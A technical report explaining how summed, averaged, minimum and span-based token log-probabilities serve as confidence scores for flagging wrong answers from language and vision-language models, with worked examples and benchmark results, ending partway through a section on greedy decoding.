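# Sequence log-probability as a signal that a language or vision-language model's answer is wrong

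## How token probabilities become a score for deciding which answers to trust

Sequence log-probability measures how likely a language model was to write a particular answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The sequence log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in the answer. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, write answers in the same way, so the score can be calculated for them too.

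Engineers use sequence log-probability as a confidence score, meaning a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is right. A system can then show the answers with high scores and hold back the others or send them to a person. The score requires little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. But a language model's basic training teaches it to predict text, so the score isn't guaranteed to track correctness, and researchers have to measure how well it does so on each task.

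### From raw scores to the probability of an answer

To choose token number *t*, the network reads the input *x* (the question, and the image if there is one) together with the earlier tokens of the answer, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁. It outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

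$$p(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the raw score of token *v*. The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. A decoding rule then picks a token, which under greedy decoding is the most probable one. That token is added to the text, and the network runs again for the next position.

The chain rule of probability combines token probabilities into the probability of a whole answer. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this repeatedly along the answer gives the probability of the full sequence as the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. This holds exactly, without assuming that the tokens are independent. Malinin and Gales (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured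 Prediction* that it also solves a practical problem, because a model can make a series of choices from a finite list but cannot directly output a distribution over an infinite set of possible texts.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with the tokens "Can" and "berra" and then a token that marks the end of the answer, at probabilities of 0.80, 0.99 and 0.95. The product is about 0.75. (The end marker belongs in the product, because without it the number would be the probability of any text that starts with "Canberra".) For a longer answer the product becomes absurdly small. Two hundred tokens at a probability of one half each give roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer working in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Logarithms avoid this because they turn the product into a sum:

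$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Summing the log-probabilities gives about −139 for the two hundred tokens and about −0.28 for "Canberra". The score is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. Because the logarithm preserves order, ranking answers by this sum is the same as ranking them by the product of their token probabilities. Each additional token can only lower the sum, which is why some people divide it by the number of tokens.

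The sequence probability is the chance that the model, sampling tokens from its own distribution, would write this exact string. Using it as a stand-in for the chance that the string is true relies on the assumption that likelier strings are more often true, which may be wrong.

### Answering some questions and declining others

Selective prediction means answering only when the confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstaining or deferring to someone else. The usual definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They pair a predictor *f* with a selection function *g*, where *g*(*x*) = 1 means that the system gives its answer and *g*(*x*) = 0 means that it declines. Two quantities describe the pair:

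$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *y* in this formula is the correct answer. On a test set, coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Take ten answers, sort them from the highest score to the lowest, and suppose they turn out right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives this:

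| Coverage | Answer just added | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | right | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | right | 2 | 22% |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 30% |

The system is right 70% of the time if it answers everything, and 80% of the time if it answers only the better-scored half. Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. This curve is bumpy because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate: when few answers remain, a single high-scoring mistake makes up a large share of them. More test data smooths out most such bumps. A bump that remains at the far left of the curve is a warning that the model's most confident answers include mistakes.

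*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two separate problems for choosing a point on the curve. The first is to maximize coverage without exceeding a set level of risk. In the example, a 10% limit on risk leaves three answers. The second is to minimize risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum. Requiring at least 80% coverage leaves nine answers, with a risk of 22%.

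The standard way to evaluate the score without choosing a threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. Three right answers score higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer, six score higher than the second, and all seven score higher than the third. The right answer therefore scores higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

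AUROC does not depend on how many answers are wrong. A model that errs on 5% of questions and one that errs on 60% can both reach 0.76, though that score is not equally useful to their users. The average height of the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) depends on both accuracy and ranking. In the example, the average over the ten rows is 0.15. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 0.06, and a random order would give 0.30 on average.

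*Selective-LAMA* (Yoshikawa and Okazaki, 2023) shows that log-probability can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on questions the model answers more accurately. BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, completed sentences about facts with a single word, and the log-probability of that word was the score. The model was right on 62% of questions about the capitals of countries and regions and 65% of questions about the languages famous people spoke. But the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.12 for capitals and 0.28 for languages. The top-scored capitals were all correct, while the two top-scored language answers were wrong, giving Latin for a Dutchman and Arabic for Muhammad Ali. Five languages made up 78% of the model's guesses, so it seems to have relied more on the wording of the template than on the person.

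All of these measures use only the order of the scores. They don't measure calibration, which is whether answers scored 0.8, for example, are right 80% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) state in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that an ideal confidence function gives a higher-loss answer a lower score, and that its absolute values don't matter.

In the ten-answer example, three right answers out of three look like zero risk, but a system with a true error rate of 63% would still get three in a row right one time in twenty. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore search over thresholds on a labelled sample. For each one, they compute the largest true error rate compatible with the observed errors at a chosen confidence level, which they make stricter to account for trying several thresholds. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network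 that was about 93.5% accurate overall. They set a limit of 1% error, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true error rate would exceed it. On separate test images, the system answered 79% of the time and erred on 0.92% of those answers. The guarantee requires future inputs to come from the same source as the labelled sample, which is a strong assumption for a deployed chatbot.

### From image classifiers to sentences

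El-Yaniv and Wiener trace the reject option to C. K. Chow, who worked out in papers from 1957 and 1970 when to abstain if the underlying probabilities are fully known. Their own theory covers a different idealised case, in which some available rule classifies everything perfectly and the learner must never err on what it accepts. The best strategy in that case is to decline whenever the rules that still fit the data give different answers. They distinguish this strategy from thresholding a soft output, which they describe as the common heuristic.

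The heuristic therefore owes its standing to experiments rather than theory, above all those in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper tested whether the probability that an ordinary trained classifier assigns to its predicted class (the maximum softmax probability) separates right from wrong predictions. It did, with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on the sentiment of film reviews. The probabilities were misleading as percentages, however. On the digits, the network's wrong predictions had an average probability of 86%, and images of random noise got 91%. The score can still work well as a filter, because a wrong prediction at 86% can rank below nearly all the right ones.

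Geifman and El-Yaniv then used the same quantity for selective prediction, though they knew of no rigorous explanation for why it worked. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they compared it with a more compute-intensive method that runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with the plain softmax score and more than 20% with the other method. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmarked uncertainty methods on ImageNet in *probly* and found that a single unmodified network was still "highly competitive" at selective prediction, though several methods clearly beat it at detecting unfamiliar kinds of images.

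Malinin and Gales extended error detection from classifiers, which make one choice, to systems that make many in a row, such as translation models. They tested groups of ten translation models and groups of six speech recognisers, averaging the predictions within each group. They sorted the outputs by uncertainty, gradually replaced the most uncertain ones with reference texts, and measured how much faster quality rose than under random replacement, on a scale from 0% (useless) to 100% (perfect).

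Malinin and Gales compared two kinds of score. One uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the output, divided by the output's length. The other uses the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible tokens. The first did better in every comparison, with 45.8% against 28.1% for English to German, 39.0% against 25.9% for English to French, and a smaller margin of 65.9% against 61.2% on clean speech. They attribute the gap to the many good ways to translate a sentence, because probability on an alternative wording raises the entropy but is not evidence against the wording in the output. They add that part of the difference between speech and translation may come from the grading, because an automatic comparison with one reference translation marks down good translations that use other words.

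In the same experiments, the English-to-German models tended to copy French sentences to the output with high confidence. The token-based score had an AUROC of 0.19 for detecting such foreign inputs, far below the 0.5 expected from chance.

### What the score costs and who can obtain it

The score needs no second pass through the model. Softmax computes each token's probability before the decoding rule selects it, so the only extra work is to store the log-probability of each selected token and add them up. This takes much less computation than sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of the output as its simplest baseline and rates the method's computation and memory demands as low, with no need for training data. The method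 can also score a single claim in a paragraph by multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens in that claim.

Computing the score requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read them directly. Customers of a commercial model depend on what the provider chooses to return, and providers have been changing what they make available.

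OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* lists a setting that returns the log-probability of each token in the output text, along with those of the top alternatives. It is less clear which models support this setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported getting the written token's log-probability from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, but said that asking for two or more alternatives caused server errors on the last three. Adding up an answer's log-probabilities requires only those of the written tokens. Users in the thread ran these requests with the model's preliminary reasoning switched off, and one quoted an error message for other models in the series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

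If that restriction carries over to the GPT-6 series, this method can't be used on OpenAI's flagship. According to OpenAI's model guidance, users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also lists the "none" setting, which turns reasoning off, for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Google offered log-probabilities for its Gemini models, then withdrew them from newer ones. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. About a year later, J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why the newer models returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended and that models numbered 3 and up no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled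 for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the feature had stopped working on 2.5 as well. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but these agree about the 3-series, and one includes the error message.

A model that supports log-probabilities may still not return them in the output format an application needs. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted to use them as a low-overhead confidence signal for classification labels, and received them until turning on structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed data format. After that, the list of log-probabilities was empty.

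## Adding, averaging or taking the lowest token probability

A forty-token answer has forty token probabilities, which must be reduced to a single number to compare with a threshold. That number can be the sum of their logarithms, the average of those logarithms, or the lowest token probability. These methods can rank the same answers in opposite orders because each is based on a different assumption about where in an answer the mistakes are.

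### The formulas

Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position *t*, in an answer of *n* tokens. The three simplest scores are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_t \, p_t$$

Adding the token log-probabilities counts every token as another place where the answer could go wrong, so longer answers tend to score lower. Averaging them removes this length penalty and works best when uncertainty is spread evenly through the text. Taking the minimum is based on the assumption that an answer is only as reliable as its least probable token. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tests such scores on computer code, argues that one low-confidence token may be enough to make the output unreliable.

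The exponential of the mean log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the exponential of the negative mean is perplexity (some papers use that word for the negative mean itself). All of these rank answers identically. *MARS* (2024) points out that the geometric mean does not correspond to an actual probability distribution, although it looks like a probability.

The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is much less sensitive than the geometric mean to very unlikely tokens. If one token's probability in a ten-token answer falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean drops by about 0.01, while the geometric mean falls by more than a third. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) consistently found better calibration with the geometric mean, partly because a few very high token probabilities raise it less than they raise the arithmetic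 mean.

Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not write:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}) \, \log p(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the written token has a probability of 0.6. If one alternative has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If forty alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 2.15, although the log-probability of the written token is the same in both cases. One can average the entropy over the answer, which again assumes that uncertainty is spread across it, or take the maximum, which picks out the most uncertain position. Since commercial services return only a few alternatives, *Functional Entropy* computes the entropy over the *K* most probable tokens and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most confident.

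Any of these scores can also be computed over part of the answer, such as the name or date that the question asks for. This assumes that any error is in that span and that the software can find the span. The crudest version uses only the first or the last token, and *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) includes both among the scores it applies to vision-language models. Using a span doesn't remove the problem of length if the token probabilities are multiplied together, because, as *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes, the product then depends on how many tokens were selected as well as on their probabilities. The score can also miss uncertainty that appears earlier in the answer. If a model gives "the city on the Seine" a low probability but writes it anyway, "Paris" is nearly certain afterwards, and the low probability lies outside the span.

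### Two worked examples

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France with two differently worded prompts. The model answers "Paris" to the first, with a probability of 0.80, and "It is Paris." to the second, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98 for its four tokens. (This example leaves out the end markers to keep the numbers simple.) The first answer has the higher summed log-probability and the second has the higher mean, though "Paris" is equally probable in both.

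The table compares the two answers about Paris with two forty-token answers. In one, 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last, a wrong date, has 0.20. In the other, every token has a probability of 0.95.

| Answer | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum | Fact-bearing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "It is Paris." | −0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 40 tokens with a wrong date | −2.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
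| 40 tokens, all at 0.95 | −2.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks the answer with the wrong date above both correct answers about Paris, because 39 high-probability tokens dilute the doubtful one. The sum ranks it below them, but partly because it is longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, would have a sum of −2.01 even though no token is doubtful. The minimum flags the wrong date, but it also gives "It is Paris." only 0.60 because the answer opens with "It", a harmless choice of words.

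### How length distorts the sum and the mean

The sum and the mean of the token log-probabilities can rank answers differently only when the answers differ in length, because the mean is the sum divided by the length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how strongly each score depends on length. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on eight translation datasets, one-sentence news summaries and school maths problems. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to score against length using 2,000 examples.

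On normalised scales, confidence measured by the sum fell as translations got longer, with slopes between 0.33 and 0.52. Confidence measured by the mean rose with length, but less steeply, with slopes between 0.01 and 0.09. On the news summaries, the mean had the larger bias, at 0.26 compared with 0.14 for the sum.

The sum's penalty on longer answers is a fault only if those answers aren't worse. In most of the translation datasets, quality hardly changed with length. In the maths problems, accuracy fell with length because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the penalty is partly justified.

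An average can favour long answers because later tokens are often easier to predict. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found that in French-to-English translation the later tokens had higher probabilities on average than the early ones. The text already written narrows down what can follow, so a long answer contains a larger share of tokens that are easy to predict. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports the same effect within single words. It compared verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher mean, presumably because the second half of a word is close to certain once the first half is there. The paper concludes that dividing by the number of tokens "appears to be too strong".

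A milder correction is to divide by something that grows more slowly than length. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tests a formula from Google's machine translation work:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t \log p_t}{\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{0.6}}$$

For "It is Paris." this divides the sum by about 1.28 instead of 4, which gives −0.63 and leaves "Paris" with the higher score. If the answer must come from a fixed list of labels, one can also drop the forced tokens, which are those with no alternative on the list. If the labels are "Canberra" and "Sydney", "berra" is forced after "Can", and counting it only inflates the mean.

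Vashurin and colleagues instead subtract the fitted line, so each answer's score shows how confident the model was compared with other answers of that length. For translation this needs no labels. They evaluated it with the measure that Malinin and Gales used, on which 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. With Llama, the correction raised the sum from 0.19 to 0.47 on Finnish-to-English translation and left the mean at 0.52. On the newer of two Russian-to-English sets, it raised the mean from 0.32 to 0.46, while the sum fell from 0.43 to 0.41. For the maths problems, the correction has to add back the real link between length and accuracy, which requires labelled examples. There it raised the mean by 0.09 and did not improve the sum, as one would expect if the sum's length penalty was already helping.

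Without the correction, neither the sum nor the mean is reliably better. On the same translations, graded by a neural quality metric called COMET, the sum did better on four datasets and the mean on three, with one tie. Mean entropy beat the mean log-probability on all eight, which reverses the order that Malinin and Gales found with translation ensembles. The two experiments differ in both their models and their grading, so it's hard to say which difference caused the reversal. The grading matters because automatic graders can have length biases of their own. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that these interact with the bias in the score.

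### Looking for the weakest spot

Correcting for length does not reduce dilution. Gupta and colleagues tried quantiles, sorting an answer's token probabilities from lowest to highest and taking the value at a chosen position. The 0-quantile is the minimum, and about 80% of the token probabilities fall below the 0.8-quantile. They used each score to decide when a small Google FLAN-T5 model should pass a question to a larger one, and compared the resulting quality with that from passing on questions at random.

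The best score varied by task. On French-to-English translation, the sum and the minimum did 2.8% better than random and the mean did 1% worse. The minimum was good at finding repetitions and unknown characters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 0.8-quantile did 7.3% better than random, while the sum, the mean and the minimum all did slightly worse than random. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the sum and the minimum did 13% worse than random and the mean did 3.6% better.

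The sum may still detect errors despite the TriviaQA result, because passing a question to the larger model only helps if that model can answer it, and the questions that leave the small model least confident may be too hard for both. No single quantile did well everywhere. A small network that combined the quantiles with the sum and the mean gained 15% on TriviaQA and 10% on MNLI, but it needed training examples labelled by whether the larger model was right where the smaller one was wrong.

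Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a compromise between the mean and the minimum that needs no labels. They expect false statements to take up several tokens in a row, such as a name or a date, whereas a single improbable token may just be a rare but correct word. Their method slides a window of three tokens along the answer, averages the probabilities inside it, and keeps the lowest average:

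$$\text{LSC} = \min_j \; \frac{p_j + p_{j+1} + p_{j+2}}{3}$$

A lone token at 0.20 between two neighbours at 0.99 averages to 0.73, while three tokens in a row at 0.60 average to 0.60. The method therefore rates the three moderately uncertain tokens as a stronger sign of error than the single very uncertain one, and taking the minimum would reverse that order. This helps when the lone token is a correct but unusual surname, but it understates the risk when the token is the wrong date from the worked example.

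They tested it on LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 models with four sets of questions. Asked to name the table-top mountains that inspired *The Lost World*, the model wrote only "The table-top mountains of the Guiana Highlands of South America," which is wrong. It had copied most of those words from the question, so they were easy to predict and diluted the signal of an error. Perplexity therefore failed to flag the answer, while the lowest window flagged it.

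With LLaMA-2 7B and answers graded by word overlap, the AUROC was 0.75 against 0.73 for perplexity on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), and 0.84 against 0.83 on TriviaQA. The gap was much wider on two sets of questions about passages, at 0.72 against 0.57 on CoQA and 0.69 against 0.46 on SQuAD, where perplexity did worse than chance.

Most of this improvement comes from scoring an answer by its least likely part, whether that part is one token or several. The paper also plots results for a one-token window, which is the lowest token probability. Across four models and four datasets, three tokens beat one by an average of about 0.02, though one token did slightly better in two of the sixteen comparisons. Windows wider than four tokens did worse, as one would expect if dilution is the problem. The paper doesn't compare the method with the plain sum, the simplest score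 in this report, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

### Giving some tokens more weight

The sum, the mean and the span scores based on them are all weighted sums, $\sum_t w_t \log p_t$. Every weight is 1 in the sum and 1/*n* in the mean, while a span score gives tokens outside the span a weight of 0. The weights could also depend on how much each token matters to the question or, for a number, on the place value of each digit.

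In *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) weight each token's log-probability using the model's attention, the internal mechanism that sets how strongly each position draws on every earlier one. They show the model its own answer and ask whether it correctly answers the question, then ignore the verdict and measure how much attention went to each token of the answer. In "On July 20, 1969, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon", the date gets more weight for a "when" question, and the names get more for a "who" question. The weights add up to one, so the score is a weighted mean.

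A model has over a thousand attention heads, separate units that each compute their own pattern of attention, and many of them have nothing to do with the content of the answer. The method therefore uses labels. On 1,000 questions with graded answers, Lin and colleagues checked which heads gave the most accurate score and kept the best ten. These are the AUROC values for Mistral 7B:

| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Attention-weighted |
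|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| CoQA | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.718 |
| Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The gain is largest on Natural Questions, but it shrinks when the labels come from another dataset. With heads chosen on CoQA, the score on Natural Questions was 0.727, compared with 0.711 for the mean, but the result varied by about 0.03 between random splits of the data. The sum and the mean are within 0.02 of each other in every row, so the choice between them matters less for short factual answers than the worked examples might suggest.

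The method adds only one short pass through the model. But it uses the model's attention values as well as its log-probabilities, so people who can only access the model through a commercial service can't use it.

### Training a detector on the whole series

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the log-probabilities as a time series and trains a small recurrent network, with about 5 million parameters, to recognise the patterns that accompany errors, instead of using a fixed formula. At each position, the network receives twenty log-probabilities, for the written token and its top alternatives, along with five quantities computed from them, such as the entropy among the alternatives. It processes the series in both directions, then averages its internal values over the 15% of positions where they are largest, so that a short stretch of uncertainty is not diluted. It outputs a probability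 that the response contains an error.

This requires far more labels than choosing attention heads. The training set had about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarisation and turning data into text. The test set also covered six new kinds of task, including maths and code.

The main measure was macro-F1, which scores yes-or-no decisions from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to right and wrong responses. With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 67 and perplexity 34. That gap exaggerates how much better HALT ranks responses, because each method had to use one threshold for all ten kinds of task, and for some kinds perplexity put nearly every response in the same class. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents, HALT had a macro-F1 of 66 and perplexity 26, but their AUROC values, which need no threshold, were 0.71 and 0.63. On code,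 HALT scored 48, lower than the 67 for average entropy among the alternatives.

In the paper's ablations, simpler classifiers that saw only summary statistics of each series reached at most 43, compared with 67 for the network that read the series in order. The network still reached 59 with one log-probability per position instead of twenty. So a good part of the information lost by averaging is in the order of the log-probabilities, and recovering it does not require many alternative tokens per position, which matters for customers who can get only the written token's log-probability.

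Shapiro and colleagues tested whether the network was simply measuring length. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT.

The detector works only for the model whose log-probabilities it learned from. The Llama detector's macro-F1 fell from 67 to 54 on log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, not far above the 51 of weighted random guessing. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor if the labelled responses are available.

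Most of the results also come from text that Llama, the scoring model, did not generate. The researchers fed it labelled responses from many sources and recorded the probabilities it assigned. On answers that Llama generated itself, the AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on the news summaries.

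## Why the probability of one greedy answer is hard to beat

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical justification for measuring a model's uncertainty with the plain sum of its answer's log-probabilities, provided that the model wrote the answer by greedy decoding. The paper argues that it is unnecessary to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary, which takes more computation. It also reports that the log-probability score did slightly better on average than five methods that each used ten sampled answers.

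The LM-Polygraph benchmark already included this score under the name "maximum sequence probability". But several well-known papers on sampling methods left it out of their comparisons, so readers couldn't tell whether sampling was worth the extra computation.

### The argument from scoring rules

A scoring rule sets the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known. Someone who gave rain a 90% chance gets a small penalty if it rains and a large one if it stays dry. A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. Aichberger and colleagues define a model's uncertainty about a question as an expected penalty under a proper scoring rule. The forecast assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the outcome is an answer sampled from the model.

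In the full version, the forecasts come from all the models that the training data could plausibly have produced, weighted by their plausibility. The expected penalty then splits into two parts. The first, called aleatoric uncertainty, depends only on how widely the given model spreads its probability over different answers. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, depends on how much the other plausible models disagree with it. Computing the second part would mean going through every plausible setting of billions of parameters, so they leave it out, as most earlier work does. What remains is

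$$U(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, S(p, y)$$

where $S(p, y)$ is the penalty when the model writes the answer *y*.

The formula for uncertainty now depends on the choice of rule. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at $-\log p(y \mid x)$, so an improbable answer costs more. Its expected value is the entropy of the model's answers:

$$U_{\log}(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

This sum has a term for every text the model could write, so it is impossible to compute exactly. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Semantic entropy, the best-known method of this type, applies the same idea to the meanings of the answers instead of their wordings.

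The zero-one rule is simpler. The penalty is 0 if the sampled answer is the model's most probable one, *y*\*, and 1 if it is anything else. The expected penalty is therefore the chance of sampling anything else:

$$U_{0\text{-}1}(x) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

Only the top answer appears in this formula. That answer's negative sequence log-probability, $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$, ranks questions in the same order.

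The two rules can disagree about which question is more uncertain. Suppose a model has three candidate answers to question A and two to question B:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answers | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1 − probability of the top answer | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| −log probability of the top answer | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Entropy ranks A as more uncertain, partly because A has more candidates. The zero-one rule ranks B as more uncertain because the model puts less probability on the top answer. The zero-one ranking seems more relevant for deciding whether to show the top answer to a user. If the model's probabilities were the true chances of each answer being right, the top answer would be wrong 25% of the time for A and 40% for B.

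That "if" is a big assumption, and the derivation still depends on it. The derivation shows that the top answer's probability is as legitimate a measure of uncertainty as entropy, since both come from proper scoring rules. It gives no reason to expect one to detect more errors than the other, so choosing between the two rules requires experiments. Vashurin and colleagues note that the top answer's probability discards much of the information in the model's distribution, which in theory could make it worse.

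The last step is to find *y*\*. An exhaustive search is impossible, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding replaces the search for the best whole answer with a choice of the best token at each position, which gives the score that Aichberger and colleagues call G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log \max_{v} \, p(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

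Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model asked to name a mountain starts with "Mount" with probability 0.6 and "K2" with probability 0.4. After "Mount" it splits evenly between "Everest" and "Logan", while after "K2" it stops with probability 0.95. Greedy decoding produces one of the "Mount" answers, which has probability 0.30, although "K2" has probability 0.38. The greedy answer can never be more probable than the top answer, so when their probabilities differ, using the greedy answer's probability makes the model look less certain than it is.

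### Why a maximum is easier to estimate than an average

In information theory, $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$ is called the min-entropy. It is the surprise, $-\log p$, of the model's most likely answer. Entropy is the average surprise over everything the model might write, so min-entropy can't be larger than entropy. For question A above, the min-entropy is 0.29 and the entropy is 0.73.

Aichberger and colleagues compare how many samples are enough to estimate each quantity to within a tolerance ε, with at most a probability δ of missing it. If the samples come straight from the model's own distribution, their two results reduce to

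$$N_{\max} \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon} \log \frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad N_{\text{entropy}} \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2}{\delta}$$

$P_\epsilon$ is the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within ε of the top one, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest log-probabilities that any answer can have. Estimating the maximum requires only one sample from the near-best answers, while estimating the average requires samples that represent the whole distribution, including rare answers with extreme log-probabilities.

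With a tolerance of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, ten samples are enough to estimate the maximum if the near-best answers have a total probability of 0.3. For the same tolerance and chance of failure, the other formula gives about 3,000 samples to estimate the entropy if log-probabilities range from −20 to 0, while methods in this literature typically use ten.

These formulas give sample sizes that are certain to be enough, but far fewer samples may be needed, especially for the entropy. The first formula gives a small number only when a small group of answers has a good share of the probability, which is common when the answer is a name. In a long text, the near-best versions might together have a probability of one in a million, and the formula would then give three million samples. The theorem applies to drawing answers at random and keeping the most probable one, so it guarantees nothing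 about greedy decoding, which doesn't draw at random.

The evidence that greedy decoding finds the most probable answer comes from a simulation. Aichberger and colleagues created artificial probability distributions shaped like those of language models, but with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and answers of two to four tokens, so that a computer could check every possible answer. Greedy decoding found the most probable answer in all but one of their settings. In that setting, beam search, which extends several partial answers at once, found it by keeping only two. Entropy estimates remained noisy even with many samples. The simulation supports the approximation only for very short answers, because four tokens are enough for "Canberra" and an end marker but not for a sentence.

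### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues then tested the score on real questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different internal design from most language models. They ran each model in a base version, trained only to predict text, and in a version tuned to follow instructions. They used over 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, over 3,600 from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages) and over 300 primary-school maths problems from SVAMP.

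The six models answered each question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. Aichberger and colleagues graded the short phrases both by word overlap with the reference answer and by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether the answer was correct. They graded the full sentences only with Llama. These three combinations of answer length and grading method, across six models, make 18 settings, each averaged over the three sets of questions.

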